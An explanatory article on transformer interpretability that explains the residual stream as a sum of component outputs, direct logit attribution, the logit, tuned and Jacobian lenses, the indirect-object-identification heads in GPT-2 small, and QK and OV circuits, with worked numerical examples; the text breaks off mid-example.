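# The residual stream and virtual weights: splitting a transformer's output into the contributions of its parts

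## What is the residual stream, and why is it a sum?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Inside, it keeps one long list of numbers for each position in the text, and each of its parts adds something to those lists. Researchers call the running list at one position the *residual stream*. Because the parts only add to it, its final value is a sum with one term per part. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, relies heavily on this fact because it lets researchers ask how much each part contributed to a prediction.

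### One prompt, from text to probabilities

The usual example is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page lists its dimensions: 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. The heads in each layer divide the width evenly, so each head works with vectors of 768 / 12 = 64 numbers.

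*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests this model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, here thirteen words and a comma. (A token includes the space before its word, so "Mary" and " Mary" are different vocabulary entries.) The model looks up each token's vector of 768 learned numbers in the embedding matrix and adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the first value of the residual stream at that position. At the last position, this value depends only on the word "to" and the position number, 14, so it contains no information about Mary.

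Twelve layers follow, each made of a set of attention heads and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones. It uses these weights to average vectors derived from the streams at those positions, then adds a projection of the average to the stream at the current position. Only heads carry information from one position to another, so only they can bring "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small) computes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds that to the stream.

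After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the 768 numbers at the final position into 50,257 scores called logits, one per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes one name $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as the other. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also gave probability to many continuations that are not names.

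### Unrolling the layers

Vectors are columns throughout, and a matrix acts on the vector to its right, as in $W_U x$. Some papers, such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), use row vectors, so their matrix products run in the opposite order.

Let $x_\ell$ be the stream at one position after layer $\ell$, with $x_0$ the embedding. Let $a_{\ell,h}$ be the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at that position, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP layer. One layer then does the following, in the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still give as the standard description:

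$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} a_{\ell,h}, \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + m_\ell$$

The attention layer adds its outputs first, and the MLP layer works from the updated stream $x'_\ell$. Substituting the first line into the second gives $x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$. The same formula, one layer lower, replaces $x_{\ell-1}$, and so on down to the embedding:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell$$

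For GPT-2 small, that makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 vectors, each 768 numbers long. The embedding can be split further into token and position terms, and each MLP output into terms for its 3,072 neurons. Real models also add constant bias vectors, which can be included as separate terms. They also rescale the stream before each layer takes it as input, which leaves this sum intact but matters when calculating the terms' effects on the logits.

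The step from "attention layer" to "144 separate heads" needs an argument, because the usual way of writing a transformer hides it. In the original formulation, the heads of a layer each produce a short result vector $r^h$ (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). The model stacks the twelve results into one vector of 768 and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut that matrix into vertical blocks, one per head, and observed that

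$$\left[W_O^{1}\; W_O^{2}\; \cdots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1}r^{1} + W_O^{2}r^{2} + \cdots$$

Suppose the stream has width 2 and there are two heads whose results are single numbers, 4 and 5. If the output matrix has columns (1, 3) and (2, 0), multiplying it by the stacked results (4, 5) gives (1·4 + 2·5, 3·4 + 0·5) = (14, 12). Calculated separately, the first head contributes 4·(1, 3) = (4, 12) and the second contributes 5·(2, 0) = (10, 0), which add up to the same (14, 12). The two methods are equal for every input. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than several small ones, but the separate version is more useful for analyzing the model because it shows what each head contributes.

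### Where the design came from

The addition solves a problem that predates transformers. Very deep networks were hard to train, and extra layers could make them worse. In *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) let part of each layer's input bypass the layer. The output was $H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot(1-T(x))$, where $H$ is the layer's ordinary transformation and $T$ is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1. They took the idea of gating from the LSTM, an older recurrent network. Unlike plain networks, highway networks did not deteriorate as depth grew towards 100 layers. Later that year, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced a simpler block without gates, $y = F(x) + x$.

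He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, unrolled that recursion into a sum of the same form as the one above. They contrasted it with a plain network, where the last vector is, nonlinearities aside, a long product of matrices applied to the input. They also tested a 110-layer image classifier in which each of the 54 residual units multiplied the running vector by 0.5 before adding its output. This multiplies the input's term in the final sum by $0.5^{54}$, which is less than $10^{-16}$. That network failed to train properly, with a test error above 20%, compared with 6.61% when the running vector was carried forward unchanged. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, rewrote such networks as a collection of many paths of different lengths. Path expansion, covered later, applies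 the same idea to transformers.

The sum is simpler in transformers than in early residual networks, which applied a nonlinear function to the running vector after each addition. Elhage and colleagues based a method for interpreting language models on this linearity, and popularised the name "residual stream". The older name for the vectors, "embeddings", suggested that each one describes only its own token, but a stream often holds information about other tokens too. They wrote that most of their mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel" and credited earlier work with the structure of the path expansion. They claimed only to have used it to work out what a model computes.

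### Reading and writing

To *read* from the stream is to multiply it by a matrix, and to *write* is to add a vector to it. Every head and every MLP layer starts with the first operation and ends with the second. The matrices that touch the stream in GPT-2 small are these:

| Matrix | What it does | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | writes the token embedding | 768 × 50,257 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | read the stream into a head's queries, keys and values | 64 × 768 each |
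| $W_O$ | writes a head's output | 768 × 64 |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | reads the stream into the MLP neurons | 3,072 × 768 |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | writes the MLP's output | 768 × 3,072 |
| $W_U$ | reads the final stream into logits | 50,257 × 768 |

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so whatever a component reads is again a sum over everything written before it. For a neuron in layer 2, for example,

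$$W_{\text{in}}\,x'_2 = W_{\text{in}}\,x_0 + \sum_h W_{\text{in}}\,a_{1,h} + W_{\text{in}}\,m_1 + \sum_h W_{\text{in}}\,a_{2,h}$$

Each term on the right is the amount that one earlier component contributes to the later one. The layers in between don't change this contribution because they only add to the stream, so a vector that a head writes in layer 1 is still present in full at layer 12.

A later component can still cancel part or all of a vector written to the stream. Suppose a head adds (3, 1) to a two-dimensional stream and a later MLP layer adds (−3, 0). A component that reads only the first coordinate now gets zero from the two vectors combined, although both remain terms of the sum. Some heads and neurons appear to routinely cancel earlier writes in this way, which complicates any claim about a term's effect.

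### No coordinate is special

The architecture gives no reason to expect a single number in the stream, such as the 412th, to stand for anything by itself. Let $R$ be a rotation of the 768-dimensional space, a matrix with $R^T R = I$. Suppose we replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $RW$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $WR^T$. The stream then becomes $Rx$ instead of $x$, and each read gives $WR^T R x = Wx$, as before. All the heads and neurons compute the same values, and the logits do not change. For example, in two dimensions, a component with reading weights (2, 1) gets 7 from the stream (3, 1). A quarter turn takes the stream to (−1, 3) and the weights to (−1, 2), and their dot product is still 7.

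Interpretability researchers therefore say that the stream has no *privileged basis*. MLP neurons do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the list of neuron values would change the result, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. In the stream, the meaningful objects are directions and the products between vectors that components write and vectors that components read. The decomposition uses only these, so its terms are the same in any rotated copy of the model.

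How exact the symmetry is depends slightly on the normalisation step. With RMSNorm, a common variant that divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, the symmetry is exact as long as the same $R$ is applied to the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix (*ARO*, 2026). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested a random rotation on a 200-million-parameter model with this kind of normalisation in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The rotation changed the test loss, about 3.02, by less than changing the random seed does.

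Trained models still treat some coordinates as special. In the same model, whose stream was 1,280 wide, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that reached extreme values. A training process that treated all directions alike would have spread large features across all the coordinates. The three researchers ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation: a model of 12 million parameters showed no such preference when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The symmetry is therefore a property of the function the network computes, and the choice of optimiser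 explains the departure from it.

### More writers than room

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each attention head's output always lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap, but the 12 heads in one layer could already fill the stream, and the model has 12 layers. The MLP layers need even more room, with 36,864 neurons in total, or 48 per stream dimension. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer with the usual four neurons per stream dimension in each MLP layer. At layer 25, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions 100 to 1, and about as many neurons in later layers read from the stream.

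Components must therefore share directions. A matrix that reads one component's output will usually also pick up part of any other output that is not orthogonal to it. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small part of the space, which leaves the rest freer for the layers. They still expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly, and preferred to trace which components read what others write. The stream is still the sum of the outputs written to it when those outputs overlap, but the overlap makes it hard to tell from a stream vector alone which components contributed what.

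### Exact, but not independent

The terms in the formula for $x_{\text{final}}$ are not independent. Each head output $a_{\ell,h}$ is a function of the streams at this position and all earlier positions just before layer $\ell$. Those streams contain everything that components in lower layers wrote, so changing an early term changes the later ones.

Removing a component can change the final value by a different amount than the component's term in the sum. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Component A writes twice what it reads, so it adds 2 and the stream becomes 3. Component B writes the amount by which the stream exceeds 2, or 0 if it does not, so it adds 1. The final value is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Without A, the stream stays at 1, B writes 0, and the final value is 1. Removing A therefore lowers the final value by 3, although A's term is 2.

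John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to calling the stream "linear" without saying in what. The stream is linear in the layers' outputs, all with weight 1, but those outputs respond nonlinearly to any earlier change in the stream, so the formula gives no guarantee about the effect of an intervention. Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is linear in the same sense, because its last vector is also a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with weight 0 on every layer but the last. He is right, so additivity alone does not make a model predictable. The weights still matter for attribution, because an early layer with weight 0 has no term to examine, whereas in GPT-2 small the sum passed to the unembedding still contains all 157 terms.

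## How can a logit be split into contributions from each component?

A token's logit is the dot product of its row of the unembedding matrix with the final residual stream. In GPT-2 small, that stream is a sum of 157 vectors, so every logit is a sum of 157 numbers, one for each component. Researchers call this calculation *direct logit attribution*. It is "direct" because each number includes only what the component's own output adds to the logit, not the effect it has by changing the outputs of later components.

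### From vectors to numbers

Let $u_t$ be the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, we can put the sum for the final stream into the dot product and multiply out:

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t\cdot x_{\text{final}} = u_t\cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_h u_t\cdot a_{\ell,h} + \sum_\ell u_t\cdot m_\ell$$

A head's term is large and positive if the head writes a long vector in roughly the direction of $u_t$, and negative if the vector points the other way. The term is zero if the vector is at right angles to $u_t$, no matter how long the vector is.

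Real models normalise the final stream before they unembed it. With RMSNorm, the model divides the stream by its root mean square, $\rho$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains are fixed weights, so we can multiply them into $u_t$ beforehand and call the result $\tilde u_t$. The scale $\rho$ depends on all the components at once, but on any one prompt it is a single number that the model has already calculated. Researchers *freeze* it, which means that they treat the observed value as a constant:

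$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde u_t\cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_h \tilde u_t\cdot a_{\ell,h} + \sum_\ell \tilde u_t\cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

The sum is exact for that prompt. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates from each coordinate and adds a learned bias at the end. The subtraction is linear, so it applies to each term separately. The bias adds the same amount to a token's logit on every prompt and can be counted as one more term in the sum.

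### Why researchers compare tokens

A contribution to a single logit can be misleading, because only the differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. If a component adds the same constant $c$ to every logit, the softmax function gives

$$\frac{e^{\text{logit}_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{\text{logit}_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j}} = p_i$$

A component that adds 5 to all 50,257 logits contributes 5 to "Mary" and has no effect on the prediction.

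One remedy is to attribute the difference between two logits to the components. The direction is then $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$, and anything a component adds equally to both names' logits cancels. The total also has a clear meaning, since it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities.

The other remedy is to subtract the average of all the rows of $W_U$ from $u_t$. Each contribution then measures how much more a component raises the logit of token $t$ than the average logit. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a component adds 7, 5 and 6 to their logits. The mean is 6, so the centred contributions are 1, −1 and 0. The first two contributions differ by 2 both before and after centring.

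The choice affects which components a researcher will notice. To finish the sentence about Mary and John, a model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. A component that raises both names' logits equally helps with the first task but contributes nothing to the difference between them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, make this criticism of earlier work on such sentences and use mean-centred logits instead. Mean-centring keeps the contributions that favour a whole category of answers, but mixes them with the contributions that pick out the right one.

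Neither remedy splits the probability of a single token into contributions from each component. The log probability of token $t$ is $\text{logit}_t - \log\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j}$, and the second term is not a sum over components. That term cancels when one token's log probability is subtracted from another's, which is another reason why logit differences are popular.

### A worked example

Take a model with a stream two numbers wide and four components. Let (1, 1) be the direction for the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, with the gains already multiplied in. The final stream is

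$$(1,0) + (2,1) + (0,-1) + (1,2) = (4,2)$$

and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(4^2+2^2)/2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$. The contributions are as follows:

| Component | Vector written | Dot product with (1, 1) | Divided by 3.162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.316 |
| Head A | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.949 |
| Head B | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.316 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.949 |
| Sum | (4, 2) | 6 | 1.897 |

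The last column adds up to the model's actual logit difference, apart from rounding. Because $e^{1.897} \approx 6.7$, the model gives the right answer about 6.7 times the probability of the wrong one. Each contribution multiplies that ratio by a factor. Head A and the MLP each multiply it by $e^{0.949} \approx 2.6$, while head B multiplies it by about 0.73, which cancels the embedding's factor of 1.37. These factors hold only while the scale stays at 3.162, and deleting a component would change the scale.

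### Splitting heads and MLP layers further

Both kinds of layer output are sums themselves, so the same step works at a finer level. If neuron $i$ in an MLP layer has the activation $g_i$ and the fixed output vector $w_i$, its contribution to token $t$ is

$$\frac{g_i\,(\tilde u_t\cdot w_i)}{\rho}$$

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so a researcher can work out which tokens' logits a neuron raises and which it lowers before running the model on any text. The activation then determines how strongly the neuron affects them.

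A head's output splits by source position. If the head gives position $s$ the attention weight $\alpha_s$ and computes the value vector $v_s$ there, the contribution of that position through this head is

$$\frac{\alpha_s\,\big(\tilde u_t\cdot W_O v_s\big)}{\rho}$$

In the example, head A's vector (2, 1) could come from two positions. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.75 on a position whose projected value is (2, 0), and 0.25 on another whose projected value is (2, 4). The weighted vectors are (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and each has a dot product of 1.5 with (1, 1). The two positions contribute equally, although one gets three times as much attention, so we can't tell from the attention pattern alone how much each position adds to the answer.

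Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this split to decide which heads to edit. Their prompts contain a system instruction, such as to answer in English, and a user instruction that contradicts it. For each head, they add up how much each instruction's tokens contribute to the model's favoured first token. If the user instruction's total is larger by some margin, they scale up the head's value vectors at the system instruction's positions and scale down those at the user instruction's positions. In the simplest setting, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. The improvement comes from the selection and the edit together, so it is only indirect evidence that the attributions are right.

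Earlier layers have already moved information between positions, so a source position is not quite the same as a source word. Chughtai and colleagues therefore trust the split for their short prompts but warn that it may mislead in longer texts.

The method also works when the output isn't a word. CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space, scores a match by scaling both vectors to length one and taking their dot product. The caption's vector takes the place of the unembedding direction, and the image's vector is a sum over the components of a vision transformer. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) split the image's vector by layer, head and image patch. Zeng and colleagues list this method as a relative of direct logit attribution.

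### The logit lens reads the running total

An older technique applies the unembedding to the whole stream in the middle of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in a post called *interpreting GPT* and named it the *logit lens*. It takes the stream after layer $\ell$, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and unembedding as if the model ended there:

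$$\text{lens}_\ell(t) = u_t\cdot\text{norm}(x_\ell)$$

The lens reads the partial sum up to layer $\ell$, and direct logit attribution reads each of its terms.

The post tested the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream 1,600 numbers wide. Readings from the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech, then better guesses that gradually approached the final prediction, often well before the last layer. For example, when the model had to complete "aut" as "autoregressive", an early reading was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive". When the correct next word was a repeat of "plasma", it appeared only in the last few layers.

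In the worked example, the lens gives 1 / 0.707 = 1.414 for the embedding alone. After both heads, the stream is (3, 0), with a root mean square of 2.121, and the lens reading is still 3 / 2.121 = 1.414. After the MLP, it rises to 1.897. A researcher using only the lens would conclude that the heads had no effect on the balance between the two answers, but direct attribution gives them a combined contribution of 0.949 − 0.316 = 0.633. The results differ because the lens divides each partial sum by its own root mean square, whereas attribution divides every term by the root mean square of the final stream. The change in the lens reading from one layer to the next is therefore not the layer's contribution.

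The lens is better suited to finding when a prediction forms. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained the same 48-layer GPT-2 on short biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as their university. They trained a second copy without the contradictions, then used the lens to measure how uncertain each model's prediction was after every layer. Uncertainty fell at the same pace in both models until layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the model trained on consistent data but rose in the other, so the conflict affected the prediction only in the last few layers. To find which heads were responsible, they had to examine heads separately and swap their outputs.

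### What later lenses change

The logit lens works only if a direction in the middle of the model already has the meaning it will have at the end. This is often roughly true because each layer adds to the stream, but it isn't guaranteed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's *tuned lens* uses a learned matrix and bias for each layer to translate the stream into a form the unembedding can decode. These are trained so that the decoded prediction matches the model's own final prediction.

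In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which a function's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. Here it describes how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts:

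$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x_\ell)\big)$$

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this reduces to the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The top words are those that the stream tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Barez and colleagues note that concepts without a single-token name are also hard to detect with any of the three lenses.

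Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens on other models have had mixed results. A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original experiments while averaging over only 25 prompts. A reimplementation on GPT-2 was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's top prediction, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on the five tokens after that, where averaging over later positions should have helped. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results may be weak evidence about other models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports on two models that run the same layers several times. A single lens aimed at the final output failed as a readout on both, but a set of lenses, each aimed at the end of one loop, worked.

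An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the average favours directions in which a small change grows from layer to layer, has a steady effect across later positions, and acts the same way in different texts. They confirmed this in four open models. A direction can have these properties and still account for very little of the stream's variation.

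With a lens of this kind, $J_\ell\, x_\ell$ also splits into one term per earlier component, because $J_\ell$ is a matrix. Unlike the terms in direct attribution, these terms estimate a component's influence through all later layers, averaged over many texts, and they do not add up to the logit on a given prompt.

### Who writes the name?

The best-known use of the decomposition is the study of GPT-2 small that supplied the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues call the task *indirect object identification*. A model can solve it by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. They identified 26 heads that do most of this work and sorted them into seven types:

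| Head type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition |
| Previous token | token after the first "John" | copies information about "John" there |
| Induction | second "John" | attends to the token after the first "John" and signals the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | last token | attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers' attention away from that name |
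| Name mover | last token | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | last token | attends to a name and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | last token | copies "Mary" if the regular name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Before projecting any outputs, Wang and colleagues used an intervention they call path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let this replacement affect the logits through the stream and the MLP layers, but not through other heads. The resulting effect is close to the head's direct contribution, but it also includes the MLP layers' response.

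Five heads in the last three layers stood out. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference in favour of "Mary", the right answer. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 increased the difference, so these two heads normally reduce it.

Wang and colleagues then projected the heads' outputs onto the unembedding to help explain what the five heads do. The three helpful heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. Over 500 samples, the more one of these heads attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. They left out the final normalisation here because their attempts to include it were complicated and gave similar results.

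Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a single name. For the three name movers, that name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative name movers scored 98%, against an average of 12%. The negative name movers therefore lower the logit of the name they attend to as reliably as the name movers raise it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from very confident mistakes.

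A list of direct contributions leaves out much of what the other types of head do. S-inhibition heads are essential to the task, but they act indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend. Backup name movers normally do little of the copying, so their contributions on an ordinary run don't reveal their role. Wang and colleagues found the remaining types by working backwards from the name movers, intervening again at each step.

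### Facts as sums of partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues studied how the open model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's contribution to the correct answer by source position and compared the part from the subject ("The Colosseum") with the part from the relation ("is in the country of"). They call a head a *subject head* if the subject's part is on average more than ten times the relation's, a *relation head* if the reverse holds, and *mixed* if it falls in between.

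Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject, whether or not those facts answer the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still raise "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, and their outputs depend little on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with those from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, which supports this claim. The MLP layers at the last position also raise many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one. For a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, only Italy is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country, so all these components raise its logit and it ends up with the highest total.

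For example, a model could decide whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, adding another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always giving "false" a logit of 1.5. The logit for "true" exceeds 1.5 only when the number passes both tests. It is 2 for 12, so the model answers "true", but only 1 for 8, which is not divisible by 3, so the model answers "false".

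The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, restricted to prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens. The cut-off of ten for sorting heads is also a choice. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The study is still a good example of what mean-centring and source positions add. If it had measured only the difference between two countries' logits, most of the relation heads' contributions would have cancelled out.

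### Accounting for an answer learned from the prompt

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Gao and Gao applied the decomposition to newer models and a task whose answers the models could not have memorised. Each prompt lists sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. The score, or *margin*, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For one-token labels, this is the difference between the two logits. The margin is measured in nats, and at 1 nat the correct label is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the other.

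They first checked whether all the contributions add up to the model's actual margin. The sum differed from the margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. The formula is an identity, so these gaps probably come from running the models in 16-bit arithmetic.

They then compared the contributions on prompts with twelve labelled examples before and after a change that made the other label correct. In Qwen, the margin moved from +0.68 to −0.65, a swing of −1.33 nats:

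| Written by | Contribution to the original margin | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Remainder | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Many heads contribute to the swing. In Qwen, 14 of the 1,152 heads account for half of it and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 of the 576 heads account for half and 45 account for 80%. No head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so even a head whose contribution completely reverses can account for at most 0.4 nats of the change. At least four heads would have to reverse this way to produce the 1.33-nat swing. Searching for a single head that produces the answer, as one might after the name-mover result, would fail here.

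Gao and Gao also used the contributions to predict that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They call this weak support. The contributions are exact for the original run, but they did not predict the effect of removing these heads well.

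This task also has negative heads: about two dozen heads in Qwen lower the logit of whichever label came last in the prompt, much as negative name movers lower the logit of a name. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the margin by 1.39 nats and left the model biased towards the most recent label. These heads lower the logits of some correct answers, but they also keep the model from relying too much on the order of the examples.

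The table attributes most of the answer to the last six layers, but the information comes from earlier layers. Heads in layers 21 to 29 compare the new sentence with the earlier examples and copy the matching labels to the final position. Later heads read this output and turn it into logits. In a separate set of prompts with rare-word labels, Gao and Gao changed the class of the examples and transferred only the outputs of twenty of the earlier heads from the changed prompt to the original. This produced 60% of the full change in the margin. Only about a third of this effect reached the logits directly. The rest passed through later attention heads and MLP layers, so it is counted in their terms of the sum.

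## How does an attention head factor into a QK circuit and an OV circuit?

An attention head's query and key matrices control how much weight each position gets, and its value and output matrices control what the head writes. In both cases, only the product of the two matrices affects the result. Elhage and colleagues call the path through queries and keys the *QK circuit* and the path through values and outputs the *OV circuit*. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, researchers can write each circuit as a table with an entry for every pair of tokens.

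### Four matrices become two

In the usual description, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$ at every position $i$. The score that a destination $i$ gives to a source $j$ is the dot product of the destination's query and the source's key:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one over the positions up to $i$. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by $W_O$. This matrix is the same for every source, so it can move inside the sum:

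$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Real models also divide each score by the square root of the head width, or by 8 in GPT-2 small. The 2021 formulas omit this step, as *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* points out, but $W_Q$ can absorb this constant factor. The weights can also absorb biases if the stream has an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

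Queries, keys and values have no meaning apart from the products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^T W_K$ changes the queries and keys but not the scores, because $W_Q^T M^T (M^{-1})^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K$. Likewise, replacing $W_V$ by $MW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ changes the values but not the output. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the tenth number of a key stands for.

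Both products are 768 × 768 matrices in GPT-2 small, but their rank, the number of independent directions in their output, is at most 64. $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, but the 98,304 numbers in $W_O$ and $W_V$ determine them all. It first maps its input to a value vector of 64 numbers, so at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions have no effect on what the head copies from a source, as long as its attention weights stay the same. As Bau Lab notes, the subspace that the matrix can use depends only on the model's learned weights, so it is the same for every text.

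Nobody runs a model with the multiplied-out matrices, because the narrow ones are much cheaper to use. The products are for analysis.

### A head small enough to work by hand

Take a stream two numbers wide and a head of width 1, with $W_Q = (1, 0)$, $W_K = (0, 1)$, $W_V = (1, 1)$ and $W_O = (0, 2)^T$. The two products are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

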